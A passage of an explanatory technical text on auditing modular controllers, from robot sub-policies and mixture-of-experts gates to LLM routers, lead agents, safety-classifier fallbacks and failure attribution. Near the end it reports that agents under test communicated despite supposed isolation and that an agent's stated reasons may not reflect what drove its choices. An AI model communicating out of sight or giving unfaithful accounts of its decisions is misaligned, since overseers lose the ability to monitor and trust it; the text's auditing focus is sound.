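A record can contain every entry in the first table and still give the wrong impression. "Keep-clear active" identifies the part that moved the robot, but not why the controller chose it. If the controller is a learned selector, logging its scores leaves open why it gave those scores. The part may also no longer do what its name suggests, as with the degenerate options described earlier. And if a gate sends nearly every situation to the same one or two experts, the name of the chosen expert explains little about any particular decision.

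Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed research that used saliency maps and found that the explanations drawn from them were often impossible to falsify. They suggest treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the situation and checking whether the agent responds as the explanation implies. If the recorded explanation is that the robot waited in the doorway because a person was nearby, then removing that person from the recorded state should make the robot move. If it still waits, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

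### Whether learned experts have nameable roles

When training decides how the parts divide the work, people have to name the parts afterwards. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to split its reward into channels without telling it what the channels should be. They tested it on Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots sharks, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen. With two channels, one had higher values when the submarine rescued divers or refilled its oxygen, and the other when it shot sharks.

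The researchers then let each channel control the submarine alone. The rescue channel stayed close to the surface. The shark channel played much more aggressively and soon died from lack of oxygen. This supports the name "shark-shooting", because a channel that doesn't account for oxygen should fail this way. The evidence comes from videos and action counts in a single game.

Shen and colleagues looked for roles among the five experts in a mixture that controlled a real robot arm in nine tasks. The experts specialised in phases that occurred across tasks. One mostly moved the gripper at the start of a task and withdrew it at the end, while another aligned the gripper with objects such as a computer mouse. They also tested each expert alone on three tasks, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Success rates ranged from 47% to 70%, compared with 87% for the full mixture.

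A single expert could therefore often complete a whole task, so "alignment" describes where that expert is most useful, not everything it can do. With about 30 runs per expert, much of the difference between 47% and 70% could be chance. The researchers also chose the experts' names after looking at the plots. In a stricter test, people would name the experts from half of the recordings and then predict which expert is active in the other half.

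Roles that people assign in advance are easier to explain, but they may reduce performance. When Shen and colleagues assigned experts to task categories by hand, the arm succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 86% when the experts divided the work themselves.

The learned division was also sensitive to one training setting, which controls how strongly the experts must cover all situations between them. These are the success rates in a separate test on eight simulated tasks:

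| Setting | Success rate | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23% | All avoided learning the hard parts of the tasks |
| 0.01 | 76% | Specialised |
| 0.1 to 10 | 59–63% | Behaved much like one ordinary policy |

In every row, a log would have recorded exactly one expert's name at each step. Only tests could have shown that the name was informative in the second row and much less so in the others.

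A different failure, often called gate collapse, occurs when an expert that is slightly better early in training gets most of the practice, as Deliver did in the earlier docking example. The gate may then use that expert for nearly everything. Designers often add a training penalty for uneven use, but even use doesn't show that the experts have distinct roles, because a gate that chose experts at random would also use them evenly. On the nine real tasks, a standard mixture with such a penalty succeeded in only 58% of runs. That result comes from one system, so it is weak evidence of how often gates collapse in other controllers.

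### Testing the labels

Before running any test, the designer should write down what each label predicts. Otherwise almost any result can look like a confirmation.

| Test | Result that counts against the design |
|---|---|
| Run each part alone | A part is no better at its own objective than the other parts |
| Remove a part or swap it for another | Behaviour doesn't change where the label says it should |
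| Measure how often the controller uses each part | Use doesn't depend on the situations that the label describes |
| Sweep the weights in fine steps | Behaviour jumps close to the setting in use |
| Replay decisions from the record | The program chooses a different action |

When the designer runs a part alone, it helps to measure every objective. Suppose the results are these:

| Part running alone | Deliveries per hour | Seconds near people per hour | Energy per hour |
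|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 12 | 90 | 100 |
| Keep-clear | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Save-charge | 11 | 85 | 97 |

Keep-clear delivers nothing but is by far the best at keeping its distance, so its name is accurate. Save-charge saves almost no energy and behaves like a second copy of Deliver, so the log entry "Save-charge active" would mislead an auditor even if the robot completed all its deliveries.

Removing a part shows whether it affects what the whole system does. For a sum of Q-values, a program can go through the log, leave out one part's values and count how many choices change. In the earlier example, the robot would wait if delivery's values were left out, but would still go if Keep-clear's were. It is fine for Keep-clear to make no difference to one decision, but if leaving it out changes only 2 of 1,000 decisions made with a person close by, it has almost no influence where it matters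 most. The designer should also run the altered robot in a simulator, because a small change in one decision can lead to very different situations later.

For usage, a convenient summary is the effective number of parts,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where pᵢ is the share of decisions in which part i is active. Three equally used parts give 3. Shares of 96%, 2% and 2% give about 1.1. A low number isn't a fault in itself, since a robot with a good battery should rarely need Save-charge. The more informative comparison is between situations. If Save-charge is active in 90% of decisions with a low battery and 1% of the rest, the controller uses it as its name suggests. If the figure is 30% in both cases, its use has nothing to do with the battery.

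The Pac-Man agent's behaviour changed sharply when one weight changed by only 0.005. A sweep in steps of 0.1 would show very different behaviour at two neighbouring weights, but not where between them the boundary lies. The designer can locate it more closely by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the interval that contains it. Five tests narrow an interval of 0.1 to about 0.003. The weight in use is too close to the boundary if retraining could move the boundary past it.

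Replaying decisions is the easiest test to automate. A program loads the recorded versions, state and random draws, reruns the decision, and checks that it gets the recorded action. If 299 randomly chosen decisions all match, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the day's decisions would fail to match. Different hardware may round numbers differently and reverse a near-tie, but any other mismatch means the record lacks something, such as a network's internal memory or an operator's override. A perfect replay shows that the record is complete, but not that its labels are true, because a mislabelled part replays the same way as a correctly labelled one.

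If a part fails these tests, the designer can retrain it on its own reward or rename it after what it does. Until then, a neutral label such as "part 3" is safer in the log than "Save-charge", because "Save-charge" could lead an auditor to assume the robot was saving energy.

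## Building the hierarchy from language models

Designers also build hierarchies out of language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such an agent acts by writing text and calling tools such as a web search. Most of its parts are complete agents rather than specialists in one objective, and they differ in ability, cost and speed. The controller chooses which one handles a request or a piece of it.

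### Routers

A router sends each request to one of several models. The router in Microsoft's Foundry service is a small trained model that is not itself a language model. Microsoft describes three steps:

1. The router analyses the full request, including the conversation so far and the available tools, to judge what it asks for and how hard it is.
2. It estimates which model in its pool would give the best result. The customer's chosen mode (Cost, Balanced or Quality) also affects the choice.
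3. It forwards the request to that model, and the response names the model.

This is a learned selector that runs one part at a time, and the mode works like a coarse setting of the weights. Microsoft discloses the inputs, the kinds of training examples and the aim of each mode, but gives no formula or threshold. A customer therefore can't predict which model a new prompt will reach, and can only send many prompts and count how many reach each model.

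The pool of models can also change. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes an update that added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and removed four older models. Customers on default settings received the update without redeploying anything, so their applications could start to behave differently. Adding a small model can also shorten the longest prompt that is sure to work, because the router might pick the model with the lowest limit. Customers can avoid unexpected changes by restricting the router to a fixed list of models, which gives them a chance to test new models before adding them.

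According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, the router for Copilot, a coding assistant, combines a system that tracks which models are available and working well with another that evaluates the task. GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026) lists some of what the second system considers, such as how hard a bug is to diagnose and which tools the task needs. Users can see which model produced each response. But the same prompt may reach a different model at a busy hour, so an auditor replaying the choice needs the availability data from that time as well as the prompt.

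OpenAI has largely moved away from automatic routing in ChatGPT. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the selection rule kept changing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed this switching for users on its free and cheapest paid plans. According to The Decoder, many users had found the system opaque.

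According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, by late 2026 ChatGPT users mostly picked the model and the amount of thinking themselves. Some automatic switches remain, and at least one follows a published rule. A subscriber on the $200 plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium. Unlike the learned router's choices, this switch can be predicted by anyone who knows the usage count.

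### Lead agents and sub-agents

A lead agent splits a task into parts and describes each part to a sub-agent in plain language. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of one such system, which answers research questions with the company's Claude models:

1. The lead agent analyses the question and saves a plan to memory, in case the conversation grows too long and the system cuts off the beginning.
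2. It creates sub-agents and gives each one a task.
3. The sub-agents search at the same time, each in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once), and return their findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to create more sub-agents.
5. A separate agent adds the citations.

The controller, or lead agent, gives sub-agents written instructions, and vague instructions caused many of the early failures in Anthropic's system. When the lead agent wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each task needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions also created as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions, so the developers added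 guidelines to the lead agent's instructions, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and two to four sub-agents for a comparison. A language model may not follow such guidelines, so a designer who needs a firm limit should use an ordinary program to count the sub-agents and block any beyond the limit.

On Anthropic's own test, the system with a Claude Opus 4 lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The gain is hard to attribute to the division of labour, because the winning system probably did nearly four times as much computing as the single agent. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about 4 times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure information, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Separate context windows do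 let a system use more tokens on one question, but a designer choosing between one agent and several should compare them with the same token budget.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users define their own sub-agents. Each sub-agent has a description, a sentence or two of ordinary language about when to use it, such as "Use for running tests and analysing failures". Claude Code delegates a task when it matches a sub-agent's description, though the wording of the user's request also affects the choice. Selection therefore depends on both the description and a language model's interpretation of it, and only the description can be inspected.

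The definition can also list the tools a sub-agent may use, which is a much firmer limit. If the list contains only tools for reading files, the sub-agent can't edit one, regardless of its instructions or the lead agent's message. Including a tool that runs arbitrary commands removes most of that protection. So does leaving out the list, because the sub-agent then inherits every tool available to sub-agents.

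### Classifiers that hand over risky requests

Anthropic runs safety classifiers on requests to several of its models, and another model can often answer a request that a classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what happens when a developer switches on the default fallback:

1. A classifier declines the request and normally reports a category, such as "cyber" or "bio".
2. The system looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. If there isn't one, the refusal stands.
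3. The recommended model receives the same request and answers it, unless its own classifiers decline it too.
4. The response names the model that answered. A marker in it records which model declined, which took over and why.

The replacement depends on the topic and on the original model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* give these rules for the company's apps:

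| Topic | From Fable 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Some work on building advanced language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |

The table is as easy to read as the delivery robot's three-line rule, but a learned classifier decides whether a request falls under one of the table's rows. Anthropic publishes examples of each topic and warns that harmless work can also trigger a switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page that an agent opens mid-task can trigger a switch. A designer can therefore predict where a blocked cybersecurity request will go but not exactly which requests the classifier will block, whereas the designer of the braking shield could calculate when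 it would act.

After a fallback, Anthropic's API usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. Those responses carry no hand-over marker because no model declined the request, so an auditor has to check the list of attempts that comes with each response to find them. If the replacement model is overloaded, the original refusal stands, so the same request can get an answer at one moment and a refusal the next. A developer who has tested particular models can name up to three replacements in a fixed order, which removes one source of variation.

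OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI acknowledges that they may sometimes reroute legitimate work. At first, the checks applied mostly to whole accounts, so one suspicious request could affect later harmless ones. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead. For its newer models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI may temporarily limit API access while it reviews activity.

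Switching also complicates testing. If GPT-5.2 answers a tenth of the questions in a test of GPT-5.3-Codex, the score reflects both models' answers. According to *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's evaluation tool Inspect supports Anthropic's fallbacks and records which model produced each output. A tester can then score the two models separately.

### Merging models tuned for different objectives

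Suppose a designer has one model tuned to be helpful and another tuned to be cautious. *Rewarded soups* (2023) merges such models by averaging their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ.

Here θᵢ is the full list of parameters of model i, and the shares λᵢ add up to 1. The result is a single network, and the designer can make it more cautious by changing the shares, without further training.

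It is surprising that averaging parameters works, because it is not the same as averaging what the networks compute. For example, a network that computes y = a × b × x will compute 2x both when a = 1 and b = 2 and when a = −1 and b = −2. Averaging these parameters gives a = 0 and b = 0, so the merged network always outputs 0. *Rewarded soups* relies on an earlier finding that this kind of failure tends not to occur when all the networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Its experiments support this for language models, image captioning, image generation and simulated walking, and the merged networks came close to the Pareto-optimal trade-offs.

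Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, keep the models separate and combine their predictions for each token. Their method, MOD, depends on how developers usually tune such models. Tuning rewards good responses but penalises a model for moving away from a reference model. In the most common version, the best possible model for reward Rᵢ gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

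πᵢ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(Rᵢ(x, y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Now raise each tuned model's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results. If the weights add up to 1, then

π₁^w₁ × … × πₙ^wₙ ∝ π_ref × exp((w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ)/β).

The right side of the formula is the best model for the weighted sum of the rewards, so the designer gets that model without training it. This requires all the models to share the same reference model and β, and it assumes that each reached its own optimum. The formula applies to complete responses, so choosing one token at a time only approximates it.

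MOD is a weighted form of the normalised product from the trolley example, so it favours tokens to which all the models give a reasonable probability. Shi and colleagues report that MOD earned 12.8% more reward overall than a parameter-merging method when they weighted three objectives equally. However, MOD has to run every model for every token, whereas a merged network needs no more compute than one model. MOD is clearly better for an auditor, because its log can hold each model's probability for each token and show which model made the answer more cautious. A merged network has no separate parts to record, and the tester has to treat each setting of the shares as a new model.

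Someone still has to choose the weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by preparing for the worst weights. It generates text in blocks of several tokens and chooses each block's probabilities to achieve

max over π of min over w of Σ w_g V_g(x, yᵗ; π),

where yᵗ is the text so far and V_g is the expected reward on objective g. If the weights can't be negative and add up to 1, the worst choice puts everything on the objective with the lowest value. Suppose one continuation scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5. An equally weighted sum can't separate them, but the robust rule picks the second.

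### Experts inside a single model

Many language models contain parts called experts, but these are not sub-policies with objectives of their own. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small gate scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

h = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x),

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ is the expert's weight.

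An expert outputs another list of numbers for later layers to transform, not an action or a probability for the next token, so a tester can't run one expert alone and watch what it does, as they could with Keep-clear. The experts also have no separate rewards. Training adjusts all of them and the gates together to improve the whole model's output, often with an extra penalty for uneven use. The main purpose of dividing the model into experts is to have many parameters without using them all for every token.

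The gate chooses again for each token in every such layer, so a model with 50 of these layers makes 25,000 choices for a 500-token answer. Some experts may respond mostly to computer code or to one language, but a researcher would have to test them to show that, and that specialization still wouldn't make "safety" or "cost" any expert's objective. A log of these choices therefore can't replace a record of which sub-agent acted.

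### Training the lead agent

Most of the systems above rely on written instructions, but researchers have begun to train the controller. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Puppeteer (2025) as the earliest explicit example of this among the systems it covers. Puppeteer learns which sub-agent should take the next turn. The reward depends only on the team's final result, and a separate network estimates how much each choice contributed. The sub-agents stay frozen, so their existing abilities limit the gains, much as a fixed set of options limits the robot's controller.

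*E³-Orch* (2026) trains a lead agent that sets milestones, plans which tasks depend on which others, and delegates the tasks. During training, the method tries several decisions from the same point and compares the outcomes, which shows more directly which decision mattered. The reward for a run τ increases with task performance U(τ) and completeness Q(τ), which measures whether the plans are well formed and executable, and decreases with cost C(τ). As with the robot, the designer must choose the exchange rates between these quantities. If cost is weighted too heavily, the lead agent may learn to skip a check that would have prevented an error.

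Freezing the sub-agents makes testing easier, because any change in behaviour after training must come from the retrained lead agent. The old test results still aren't fully reusable, because the lead agent may now give the sub-agents instructions that nobody has tested.

*AOrchestra* (2026) makes those instructions easier to record by giving each delegation four explicit fields: the instruction, the context, the tools and the model that will do the work. An auditor can compare two delegations field by field and see, for example, that the second sub-agent received the same instruction but lacked a file. The lead agent learned by imitating expert examples instead of by reinforcement learning, though according to the paper, other training methods would work with the same format.

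### Tasks without entry and exit conditions

A task such as "Research the semiconductor shortage" lacks the kind of entry and exit conditions that the earlier contracts require. No program can check whether every possible result of one sub-agent is a suitable starting point for the next, so the product of the sub-agents' success rates is not a guarantee for the whole system.

A designer can recover a little of this by putting checkable conditions around the text. A program can reject a result that lacks a required field, cites a file that doesn't exist or arrives after too many tool calls. For a coding task, the exit condition could be passing a fixed set of tests. It is much harder to check whether a summary is accurate and complete. Anthropic used a language model to score its research system's answers, but human testers still noticed problems that the automated tests had missed, such as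 a preference for low-quality websites.

A sub-agent's measured success rate also depends on the lead agent. Anthropic reports that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how sub-agents behave, and that agents may act differently when given the same prompt twice. If a sub-agent succeeds on 95 of 100 test tasks, the result applies to tasks worded like those 100. After someone edits the lead agent's instructions, the tester should collect new examples of the tasks it delegates and test the sub-agent on them.

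Problems can also arise between the parts. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST, an analysis of more than 1,600 records that identified 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. Poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents under test had communicated with one another. These agents were not specialised sub-policies, but the case shows why checking each part separately is not enough.

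### Records made of text

In a system of language models, the decision record is mostly text, and some of that text gives reasons. A lead agent might write, "I am using the log-reading agent because the files are long." The model generated that sentence in the same way as the rest of its output, so it may describe what determined the choice or may only be a plausible explanation. Anthropic's API lets developers read a summary of a model's reasoning, but its classifiers block requests to reproduce the reasoning in full, so the auditor may be reading a summary of an account that may not be accurate.

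The auditor can test a stated reason by changing the situation, as Atrey and colleagues recommend. Here, that means replacing the long files with short ones and running the decision again several times, because the output varies. If the lead agent picks the log-reading agent in 18 of 20 runs with long files and 17 of 20 with short ones, the length of the files probably wasn't the reason.

Summaries cause another gap in the record. A sub-agent in Claude Code returns only a summary to the main conversation, which saves space there. If the summary omits a warning, the lead agent's next decision looks careless in the main log, even though the agent never received the warning. The record should therefore include each sub-agent's full transcript and the summary it returned.

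### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Even with complete transcripts, someone has to find the mistake, and a long run may contain hundreds of steps. Researchers call this failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two scores. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the exact step that caused the failure. Agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step. High agent accuracy is much easier to achieve, because in a system of three agents a random guess would be right about a third of the time.

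Researchers also disagree about what the step is. The mechanistic study uses the earliest error that ultimately makes the system fail. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation fails.

Suppose a sub-agent misreads a date at step 4. The lead agent could check the date at step 9 but doesn't, and submits the wrong answer at step 12. Under the first definition, the sub-agent caused the failure at step 4. Under the second, the lead agent caused it at step 12, because the run could still have succeeded until then. The first definition is more useful for finding a faulty part, and the second for deciding where to add a check. A report that names a responsible agent should state which definition it uses.

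The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the step where the error occurred. As *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) explains, two multi-agent systems produced these runs using GPT-4o, a much older model than those in current use. In the benchmark's three basic methods, a language model reads the whole record at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly chooses which half contains the error. Halving needs only six answers for a 64-step record, but one wrong answer makes the search end at the wrong step. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all six are right 53% of the time.

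*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead models how an error spreads from one step to later ones. It reports the highest step accuracy among the methods it compares, on both parts of Who&When. A variant in which a language model screens the record directly had these scores:

| Runs from | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed systems | 53.5% | 19.0% |
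| Automatically generated systems | 42.1% | 29.4% |

On the first set, this variant identified the right agent about half the time but the right step less than a fifth of the time. All the methods compared had much lower accuracy on steps than on agents. The benchmark is so small that one extra correct answer raises a score by more than half a percentage point, so a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

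Two other approaches make the task more specific. AgentRx, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* also describes, has a language model write rules that a correct run should satisfy. It then checks every step against those rules and gives the violations to a second model, which judges the cause. AgenTracer is a small model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. Newer benchmarks cited in *RecordRoute* (2026) include LongRCA Bench, for finding the original cause in long runs, and CatchBench, for determining when someone could have caught the failure.

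At these levels of accuracy, a designer can use automatic attribution to decide which steps to look at first, but shouldn't retrain or remove a sub-agent because of it. A better test is to correct the suspected step's output and rerun the task from that point. For example, if correcting the date at step 4 raises the success rate from 2 in 20 runs to 17 in 20, the misread date very probably caused the failure.
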